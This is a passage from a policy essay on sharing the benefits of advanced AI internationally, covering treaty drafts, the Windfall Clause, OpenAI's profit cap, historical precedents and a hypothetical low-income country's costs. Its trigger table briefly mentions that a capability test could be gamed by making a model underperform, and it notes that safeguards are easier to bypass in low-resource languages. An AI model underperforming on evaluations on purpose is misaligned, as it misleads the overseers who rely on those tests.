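- to regulate frontier AI at home so that it doesn't cause a catastrophe
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
- to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, for example by refusing to sell them AI chips

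The benefits would compensate members for following the rules. Members could choose from subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved inference compute, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

The United States and its allies can make this offer because they contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. O'Keefe warns that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own supply chain and stayed out. He also considers it risky to share chips or model weights, because a country could keep them after breaking the agreement.

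Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes two uses for sharing AI's benefits. The first, which comes from O'Keefe, is to persuade states to join a coalition for safe AI. The second is to protect America's lead so that it can slow down and do more safety work. The United States might give rivals narrow defensive AI if they stop risky development, and give money and protection to allies that supply chips. Protecting the lead would make AI safer only if the United States then slowed down.

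Justen also points out that paying a state to give up its AI programme gives other states a reason to start one. A country with no programme, such as Malawi, would have little to offer in return for payment.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further, proposing that only one international institution develop advanced AI. Its members would share the results and ban anyone else from training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues expect cures and other scientific discoveries first, which the institution could give to every member at almost no extra cost. AI that can do most jobs would come later, and members would then have to divide the profits. The paper leaves open whether states would agree to this arrangement. A state leading in AI development would have to give up its own programme immediately in return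 for benefits that might be years away.

Draft treaties cover restrictions in much more detail than benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has one sentence on sharing, which commits countries to work "in good-faith" on measures to distribute benefits globally but specifies no amount, date or recipient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would attract members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if that failed. The main benefit in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is that members may keep large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while non-members may not.

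These treaties would also shrink the prize. All three would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits, but think the loss is justified to avoid extinction. The annotated draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology if two-thirds of its executive council agree. Members might still get new cures, but they would wait much longer for AI workers better than today's.

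### Which benefits would persuade which states

The next table gives rough judgements for three kinds of state.

| | Small state with no AI programme | Middle power | Rival frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cures** | Strong, if the offer includes delivery | Moderate: it can pay for most drugs but wants lower prices | Weak: it can develop or copy them |
| **AI workers** | Moderate: it needs power, records and trained staff first | Strong, if nobody can suddenly cut off access | Weak: it has its own |
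| **Security guarantees** | Weak, unless a neighbour threatens it | Very strong for some, such as South Korea | Weak, unless both sides accept limits they can check |

A small state gives up little by signing. Malawi would mainly have to promise not to host dangerous AI projects and to let inspectors check any large data centre. A reliable supply of malaria drugs could easily be worth that. But the giver can't withhold a drug's formula once it is published, so it has to offer things it can withhold, such as deliveries, factories and nurses' salaries.

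Middle powers have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI needs. Companies in middle powers can already rent AI workers, so cheaper access would add little. Protection against losing that access suddenly would be worth more, especially since the American export ban of June 2026. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence, while Brazil faces less of a military threat and might care more about a licence to make new drugs.

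None of the three benefits would do much to persuade China. It has strong AI models and a large drug industry, and it would be unlikely to rely on an American promise of protection. Its main worry would be that the United States might use a lead in AI against it. Proof that the United States had also stopped would address that worry, and so would power sharing, which would give China some control over the technology. A shared fear of catastrophe would help too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because each side then loses more security by breaking it.

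Benefit sharing is therefore best at persuading the states least able to start a race. It can still make a race safer, because it leaves rivals fewer places to move a risky project. But the most dangerous racers would need other reasons to agree on limits.

### Is a conditional benefit a threat?

Critics might call all this coercion. A poor country that needs a malaria drug can hardly refuse the conditions attached to it, and the states setting those conditions would be the ones that created the danger from AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that developing countries already carry heavy compliance costs without real influence over the rules. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, Fedasiuk wants the United States to lead such a coalition but warns of a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals.

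The usual reply is that an offer is not a threat, a distinction the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in a 1969 essay. Roughly, refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than they would normally expect to be, while accepting an offer leaves them better off. A country that turns down a new subsidy for AI workers is no worse off than before, so the subsidy is an offer.

This reply works for new benefits but not for things a country already has, because another country can threaten to take those away. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance and American loans for a civilian reactor, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976.

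Restrictions on AI chips can also be coercive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule from the end of the Biden administration that would have sorted every country into three groups. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions on chips, while most other countries would have faced limits that companies could exceed if they met American security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. The annotated draft treaty is more openly coercive, since non-members would lose access to chips they can buy today. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project they believed was close to building superintelligence.

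Supporters of such measures have to justify coercion. Their best argument is that no country has a right to endanger everyone else, just as no country has a right to test nuclear weapons upwind of its neighbours. That argument is only as strong as the evidence of danger, so it could justify restricting a huge training run but not a hospital's diagnostic software.

Cures are the hardest benefit to justify withholding. If everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, then withholding a cheap drug deprives patients of something they are owed, even if they have never had it. Patients would also suffer for a decision their government made. Frontier states should therefore share cures without conditions and attach safety rules only to things that create the danger, such as large chip clusters and the strongest models. Frontier states would lose some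 bargaining power over small states, but those states are the least likely to build dangerous AI.

Recipients also need a say in the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework* suggests duties that vary with a country's level of development and technical capacity, as in climate agreements. Malawi might only have to report large data centres, while a country that trains frontier models would have to accept permanent inspectors. Malawi could also ask for a vote on rule changes, so that other members could not tighten the rules without its agreement once its clinics depended on the benefits.

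## Can anyone promise now to share gains that do not yet exist?

Malawi would accept inspections now in return for benefits that might arrive in ten years, or never. The delay makes it easier to get a promise of those benefits, but it also makes the promise harder to keep, because the state or company that owes them may be far more powerful by the time they are due than when it signed.

### Cheap to sign, expensive to honour

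The Windfall Clause would make an AI company's promise to share enormous profits legally binding. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, estimate what signing would cost. They imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion every year. They discount future payments by 10% a year:

cost today = chance × yearly payment × 0.9^(years until payments start) / 0.1

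With a 41-year wait, the cost is $649 million. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave in cash that year.

The cost depends heavily on when payments would start and how likely they are. If the company instead had a 10% chance of owing the same sum starting in five years, the cost would be $288 billion. Its directors might not even be free to sign, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could reasonably expect when they approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as windfall profits came into view. If the leading developers believe their own forecasts, signing is already becoming more expensive for them, and none of them appears to have signed such a clause.

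States also find it easier to promise to share gains while nobody knows who will win. In the earlier example of a race between two states, the winner's income rose from 1 to 100 and the loser's stayed at 1. Suppose both states agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of the gain. With logarithmic utility, a state would want this deal if it thought its chance of winning was below about 93%, because the deal insures it against losing. But once it has won, it no longer needs the insurance and still owes nearly 20 times its original income.

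States usually keep expensive promises because breaking them would mean losing trade, allies or future deals. Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that a state far ahead in AI might no longer face those losses. Extremely advanced AI could give it great wealth, new weapons or even protection against nuclear attack, so it could break almost any agreement and lose little. Other states need only suspect this to refuse a deal.

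Justen calls these examples speculative, and they matter less for modest promises. A frontier state that owed Zambia a few million dollars' worth of drugs would probably deliver them to protect its reputation. The largest promises are most at risk, and they depend on the same AI that might make the giver too powerful to punish.

### What the Windfall Clause would charge

O'Keefe and colleagues propose an illustrative schedule that works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. The dollar amounts below use the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

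| Yearly profit as a share of world output | The same band in 2026 dollars | Share of profit in the band that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| **0.1% to 1%** | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profit equalled 2% of world output would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profit between 1% and 2%. In total it would owe 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. In 2026 that would be $264 billion, more than all governments spend on foreign aid in a year.

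No company has come close to the 20% band, and Anthropic is still far below even the 1% band. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. Even if all of it were profit, the company would be just over halfway to the 1% band and would owe nothing.

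Apple, by contrast, would already owe roughly $150 million for its 2025 financial year if it had signed. The clause counts profit before tax, which was about $133 billion for Apple that year, when 0.1% of world output was $118 billion. Most of Apple's profit came from phones rather than AI.

### How AI could transform the economy without a payment

The clause would raise a lot of money if one company came to dominate a very profitable AI industry. But AI could transform the economy without making any developer that profitable.

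Competition might pass most of the gains to customers. Suppose AI saves businesses and households $10 trillion a year, and ten developers each earn $100 billion. All ten are below the threshold, so none owes anything. Chipmakers or landowners might also earn more from AI than the developers do, and they may not have signed.

A developer may also spend its income on growth for many years. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It has promised to spend another $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). At its current revenue, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that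 much.

Accounting rules also affect how much a company would owe under the clause. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing. A similar adjustment in an otherwise very profitable year could reduce the amount owed to zero.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for the narrow case in which a few companies earn unprecedented profits, and that other policies should cover other cases. This is fair, but a country therefore can't count on the clause for income when AI starts to replace its exports.

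A company might try to cheat. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole corporate group. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help, because the sale price would count as profit. Splitting up might work better. If a company earning $2.5 trillion became 20 independent companies of equal size, each would fall just below the threshold, and the bill would drop from about $260 billion to zero, so the contract would also have to bind successors.

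### Choosing what sets off the obligation

A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that brings a sharing obligation into force. Profit is one option among several.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | How someone could game it | When it would probably fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One company's profit** | Auditors and tax authorities | Split the company or spend the profit on chips | Late, or never if competition is strong |
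| **AI sales as a share of world output** | Statistical offices, from company accounts | Argue about which sales count as AI | Before profit, since sales come first |
| **Measured capability** | Independent testers, if developers let them in | Hold back the best model or make it underperform | Early, perhaps before anyone earns money from it |
| **Approved medicines** | Drug regulators, who publish their decisions | Deny that AI discovered the drug | Late, but when there is something to deliver |
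| **Job losses** | Labour surveys, which many poor countries run rarely | Blame AI for an ordinary recession, or the reverse | After people have lost income |

Sales are harder to hide than profits. If Anthropic had to give away 0.1% of its revenue, it would pay about $68 million a year now, despite its losses. But a developer with thin margins would pay at the same rate as a very profitable one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using a company's market value instead, since managers can't push it down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no money, though.

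A capability trigger would give the most warning, but the developer controls most of the evidence. Anthropic has already redacted most of METR's key evidence, and a developer that owed money for passing a test would have even more reason to limit outsiders' access.

Approved medicines are the easiest to verify. A contract could avoid disputes like the one over whether AI discovered zasocitinib by covering every new drug the developer or its partners sell, however they found it. Job losses would suit a country like the Philippines, where call centres might close long before any AI company earned a windfall, but officials would have to work out how many closures AI had caused.

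A badly chosen trigger can fail even when everyone agrees on the facts. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would fund the response to an epidemic in poor countries if the epidemic met set conditions. More than 2,000 people died of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For Covid, the bonds paid about $196 million, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world.

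### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise much like the Windfall Clause and replaced it before any money was owed. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a "capped-profit" company in March 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, which controlled the company and had a mission to benefit humanity.

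OpenAI weakened the cap before removing it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise it by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. By then OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, and investors wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in 2025 but could halve that sum if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

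OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. It received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation said it would first spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI's risks.

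Whether this was a good trade for the non-profit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The next table assumes that the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total, a figure invented for the example. The table leaves out the extra shares and any dilution from later fundraising.

| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Non-profit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
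|---|---|---|
| **$0.5 trillion** | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| **$1 trillion** | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| **$2 trillion** | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| **$10 trillion** | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it pays out more. The Foundation now owns something valuable, but it gave up most of what it would have received in the extreme case the caps were meant for.

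The people who were supposed to benefit had little say in this. Investors could threaten to withhold money, and two American states could threaten to sue. A farmer in Malawi is also part of humanity, but had no right to any particular sum under the old structure and has none under the new one.

### Mining the seabed

Governments have tried to share future gains between countries before. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters should belong to all of humanity. Parts of the ocean floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. Pardo estimated that an international agency could have at least $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries by 1975.

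The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set detailed terms for seabed mining. A mining company would have to find two sites of similar value and give one to the International Seabed Authority. The Authority could keep that site for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners would also have to pay the Authority and sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms. The United States refused to sign, largely because of these rules, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

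Governments rewrote the terms in 1994, just before the convention came into force. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production, and the requirement that rich members pay for the Enterprise's first mine. They kept the reserved sites and the principle that the seabed belongs to everyone. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still hasn't ratified the convention.

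By the end of 2025, 58 years after Pardo's speech, nobody had started commercial mining on the international seabed, so there were no royalties to share. Deep-sea mining was expensive, and mines on land kept metal prices too low to justify it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law from 1980, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. If it mines under an American permit, it will bypass the Authority just when there may be gains to share.

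### Nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became a large supplier of fuel. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States instead dealt directly with dozens of countries, helping them build research reactors and training their scientists.

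The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the precedent for Stafford and Trager's sharing deal. Members that were able to help agreed to support the others' civilian nuclear energy. The benefits looked enormous. In 1974 the IAEA expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000. It had about 350, because reactors cost more than expected, electricity demand grew more slowly and accidents turned many people against nuclear power. Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa.

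Article V of the treaty covered a gain that never arrived. American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and under the treaty other members were to get this service cheaply, with no charge for research and development. The explosions spread radioactive fallout, both countries gave up on the idea, and Article V became irrelevant.

Members did get some of what they were promised. The IAEA spends roughly €100 million a year from its main technical cooperation fund on work such as cancer treatment and pest control. But the suppliers kept control of the most sensitive technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. India had never signed the treaty, yet the suppliers responded by tightening export rules for countries that had.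 In 2008 they exempted India from some of these rules.

The tighter export rules are a warning to recipients of AI, because a supplier that discovers a new danger may change the terms for everyone. A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for access to American models would face the same risk.

### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund shows what can happen when the gains exist but nobody has to pay. Companies develop drugs, cosmetics and crops using digital sequence information, which is genetic data from plants, animals and microbes that anyone can download from public databases. Governments agreed in 2024 that companies in these industries should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the fund, which is meant to protect nature and support the communities that look after it.

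The fund's designers suggested it might raise $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025, and by October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three small companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The largest payment was $5,000. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571 between them.

Payment is voluntary, and no country has passed a law to encourage it. A company that pays puts itself at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and to be sure that individual countries won't charge them again for the same data.

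The drug industry has more basic objections. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which an international drug industry federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. Some of this may be reasonable, since a drug can draw on thousands of sequences that each contributed very little. But the fund charges a flat rate, so companies don't have to trace any sequence.

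A draft decision for the UN biodiversity summit in October 2026, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the suggested rates and set up a working group, which would develop the scheme further and report to the next summit. Companies would still not be required to pay, even if governments adopted the draft in full.

The table compares the expected gains with the actual ones.

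| Promise | Expected gain | Actual gain | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seabed mining** | $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975 | No royalties by the end of 2025 | Industrial states had the terms weakened before joining |
| **Nuclear power** | At least 3,600 gigawatts worldwide by 2000 | About 350 gigawatts | Suppliers kept part of it but tightened the terms |
| **Nuclear explosions for construction** | Cheap canals and harbours | None | It lapsed with the technology |
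| **Cali Fund** | $1 billion a year | $7,085 in 20 months | It still stands, but almost nobody pays |

In all four cases the forecasts were far too high. An AI agreement could fail for the opposite reason, if the gains are so large that the payer refuses to share them. A promise can also fail because it is too generous. The 1982 seabed terms would have given poor countries more on paper, but the states with the technology wouldn't accept them.

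### Making a promise harder to break

Some early promises hold. In 1976 Alaska's voters changed the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals, a year before the trans-Alaska pipeline opened. The fund held around $80 billion in 2025. An ordinary state law later added a yearly payment to every resident. In 2016 the governor cut that payment by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut, but the savings rule in the constitution is still in force. Alaskans can vote and sue to protect that rule. Malawians would find it harder to enforce an American promise to share gains from AI, because they can't vote in the United States and would struggle to sue its government.

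Justen lists some substitutes that states could use with each other. One is to exchange small steps, so that each side can stop if the other does. China might pause some of its AI work but keep its laboratories intact until it had received what it was owed. This works only while China could still restart that work and catch up.

Another is escrow, in which a state leaves money with a neutral party and loses it if it breaks the deal. The deposit has to be large compared with the debt. If a frontier state owed $264 billion a year, as in the earlier example, a $50 billion deposit would cover a little over two months of payments. A state that had grown immensely rich from AI might accept losing the deposit.

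A stronger option is to hand over part of the asset before it rises in value. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could promise shares instead of cash, or issue bonds that turn into shares if a windfall arrives. Giving the shares now would be even more secure. If a developer worth $1 trillion gave 1% of its shares to a fund for poorer countries, the fund's stake would be worth $10 billion immediately, and $200 billion if the company became 20 times as valuable. Nobody would have to agree on a trigger or measure a model's abilities.

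Governments can freeze even shares. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. A fund could reduce this risk by holding shares in American, Chinese and European companies, so that no single government could block all of them. This would cost the companies far more than signing a promise, because they would give up valuable shares immediately, but the recipients would no longer have to trust the winner to pay.

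## What would benefit sharing have to deliver as capabilities grow?

A fund that owns shares in AI companies can send its recipients money, but money can't always buy what a country needs. During the American export ban of June 2026, foreign customers couldn't use Anthropic's best models at any price. Similarly, a new drug doesn't help a village that has no nurse to give it. As AI improves, a sharing scheme will have to deliver different things.

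### One country's bill

A hypothetical low-income country has 50 million people and an average income of $1,000 a year, so its total output is $50 billion. Half the population has electricity, and many of the country's 5,000 clinics have no reliable power. The table estimates what the country might want from each capability. Most of the quantities are assumptions, but they suggest which needs are large.

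| Capability | What the country needs | Rough quantity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI workers** | Cheap inference compute from a supplier that won't suddenly stop | 50,000 AI workers | $525 million, if AI becomes 10 times cheaper |
| **Automated research** | Research time, field trials and open results | AI for 50 researchers | $50 million |
| **Cures** | Licences, manufacture and delivery | 12 million malaria treatments and 20,000 health workers | $66 million |
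| **AI that replaces export jobs** | Money, or shares that produce it | 50,000 lost jobs | $150 million |

The country wants one AI worker for every 1,000 people, or 50,000 in total, to advise farmers, help nurses and process tax returns. At October 2026 prices, a full-time agent costs about $105,000 a year, so the total would be $5.3 billion a year, more than a tenth of the country's GDP. No donor is likely to pay that. If AI became 100 times cheaper, the bill would be $53 million, which the government might be able to pay by itself. A subsidy would help most at prices between these two.

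The lowest price, about 53 cents for an hour of an AI worker's time, also gives a rough idea of the hardware needed. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, 53 cents pays for about a quarter of a chip, so 50,000 AI workers would need about 13,000 chips. With cooling, the chips would draw around 18 megawatts, the output of a small power station. At $30,000 each, they would cost $390 million to buy. That is more than seven years' rent, and the chips would probably be out of date by then.

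Of a $50 million budget for automated research, $30 million would buy enough AI for 50 typical OpenAI researchers at October 2026 prices. The other $20 million would pay for trial plots, laboratories and the local scientists who choose the questions. The country also needs results it can use, such as seed and genetic data, in addition to a published paper. Local firms need to be able to use those results without being blocked by a patent.

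The cure in the table is a new malaria drug. Uganda, which has a similar population, has around 12 million malaria cases a year. At $3 per treatment, the drug would cost about $36 million a year. Delivering it would cost nearly as much, perhaps $30 million a year, because one health worker for every 2,500 people means 20,000 workers, at perhaps $1,500 each for pay, training and supplies. The licence might be free, as it was for generic lenacapavir.

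A different kind of cure could be far too expensive. Suppose 20,000 babies are born with sickle cell disease in the country each year. Treating all of them at Casgevy's American price would cost $44 billion, almost the country's entire output.

In the last row's scenario, AI replaces 50,000 people who each sell $3,000 of services abroad a year. Their combined income of $150 million a year includes the taxes they paid. Donors could replace it with a yearly transfer, or with a fund that holds $3.75 billion in shares and pays out 4% of its value each year. Dennis and colleagues mention a proposed "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. But a developer that spends all its income on chips pays no dividends, so the fund might have to sell some shares every year.

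The four rows add up to $791 million a year, or about 1.6% of the country's output. At the same rate per person, all low-income countries together would need roughly $10 billion a year, about a twentieth of current foreign aid. AI workers account for two-thirds of the cost, and that estimate depends more than the others on a guess about prices.

### Sharing a dangerous capability

A giver worried about misuse can often share what a model produces without handing over the model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and repair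 flaws.

The hypothetical country would benefit without using Mythos. Its banks run the same browsers and operating systems as banks elsewhere, and repairs for the flaws Mythos finds arrive as free updates. But the launch partners Anthropic named were all American, and none had a reason to check the country's own tax software. Anthropic could scan that software and send back a list of repairs. This would be safer than lending the model, though the tax ministry would have to show its code to a foreign company.

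Another option is a narrow model, which can do little beyond one job. A system that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is little use to a hacker. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already delivered documented benefits. But a country would need a separate tool for each job, and would miss the main attraction of AI workers, which is that one system can do many jobs.

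A developer can also share an older generation of its models. Since open-weight models catch up in hacking skills after six to seven months, withholding a model gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems. After that, hackers can download a model with similar skills, and the restriction mainly hurts users who can't run an open model themselves.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safe enough to give away by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

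Removing training data may work better for other dangers. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models without text related to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on that material, although they could use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, where repairing a program requires understanding how it breaks.

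For the most capable general models, the remaining option is access that the developer monitors and can revoke. Anthropic offers Fable this way, with safeguards against hacking. Such safeguards may be weaker in the countries that sharing is meant to help, because people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN brief. Before offering cheap access in Luganda, for example, a developer should test its safeguards in that language.

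*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an arrangement partway between access and ownership. A licensed organisation in the recipient country would hold the model's weights and offer access to local users, while an international agency could oversee the transfer. The organisation could keep patients' records inside the country. But it would have to protect the weights against foreign spies, which even rich companies find difficult. The arrangement would therefore suit Brazil or South Korea better than a low-income country.

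### The cost of dependence

All these options except the release of weights leave the recipient dependent on the giver. Suppose 50,000 AI workers stopped for 18 days, as long as the American ban lasted. Farmers could manage without advice for a while, but a clinic that had replaced its record-keepers with AI might be unable to find its patients' files.

A contract with the developer gives a country limited protection, because the developer has to obey its own government, as Anthropic did in June. A country that wants notice before a shutdown needs a promise from the United States as well as from Anthropic.

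The country could also keep a reserve of about 1,300 chips, which would cost roughly $39 million. These could run a tenth of its AI workers on an open-weight model, enough for hospitals and tax collection. The country would have to test the reserve regularly and replace the chips every few years. It should also keep paying some people to do the most important jobs by hand.

Recipient countries sometimes want the power to cut off access themselves. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency. She said it should, and that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a switch would protect Barbados from an AI agent that attacked its banks, but a small country would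 need backup systems before it could risk using one.

Cures and published discoveries create much less dependence. If a local factory has the formula, the equipment and the licence for a malaria drug, it can keep making pills even after its government quarrels with the United States. Sharing outputs like these is therefore often safer for both sides. But the recipient still depends on the giver for the next discovery, and a government that wants to steer its own technology may not be satisfied with receiving only outputs.

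### What current schemes offer

Most current schemes suit the AI of 2025 better than the AI in the country's bill. The table shows what each scheme has committed and which capability it fits.

| Scheme | Commitment so far | Capability it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Oxford framework** | None: it is a set of proposals | Today's models, with licensing ideas that could also help with cures |
| **UN Global Fund for AI** | A $3 billion target, but no fund yet | Chatbots and adapted open-weight models |
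| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | Talks, next in May 2027 | None in particular |
| **African Development Bank and UNDP** | A target of at least $1 billion, starting in five countries | Today's models |
| **China** | 5,000 training places and weather warnings for 30 countries | Today's models and narrow systems |
| **United States** | Export packages, and over $100 million in a 2024 partnership | Today's models, and later AI workers for those who can pay |
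| **Manchester Compact** | Britain's expertise in testing AI | Automated research, but only its dangers |

The framework that Adan and colleagues published in December 2025 covers the widest range, combining money, technology and limits on dangerous capabilities. A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposes a public store of open models and data in many languages, which an Indian supercomputing centre could host. The centre would also give partner countries credits for compute. Another proposal would create patent pools for AI techniques, modelled on those in global health, in which owners license their inventions together. Both ideas are sensible, but neither comes with a budget, and credits large enough to adapt a model would not cover running 50,000 AI workers.

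The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Its proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would give countries in the lowest tier a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, as well as a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

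According to the report, this minimum would cost about the same in most countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally between the 92 countries that the UN considers vulnerable, each would get about $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for a national AI centre and some training, but it would cover only 1.5% of the hypothetical country's bill for AI workers, even after a 10-fold fall in their price.

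The money would come from voluntary donations. One suggestion is that technology companies give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The Cali Fund is a discouraging precedent for a voluntary levy. The UN prefers to cite Unitaid, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But governments required passengers to pay that charge, so it is weak evidence that companies will volunteer.

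UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the target for a Global AI Fund at $3 billion in February 2026 (UN News, 2026). In November the fund was still a proposal. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a separate UN network on AI training, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, brought more countries into discussions of AI. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in one before. Governments, companies and academics called for stronger cooperation and a narrower digital divide, but the Dialogue is a forum and has no money to distribute. It meets again in New York in May 2027 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

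Regional banks may move faster. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UNDP began work on their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026. The hypothetical country would gain only if it were among the first five countries or the programme grew.

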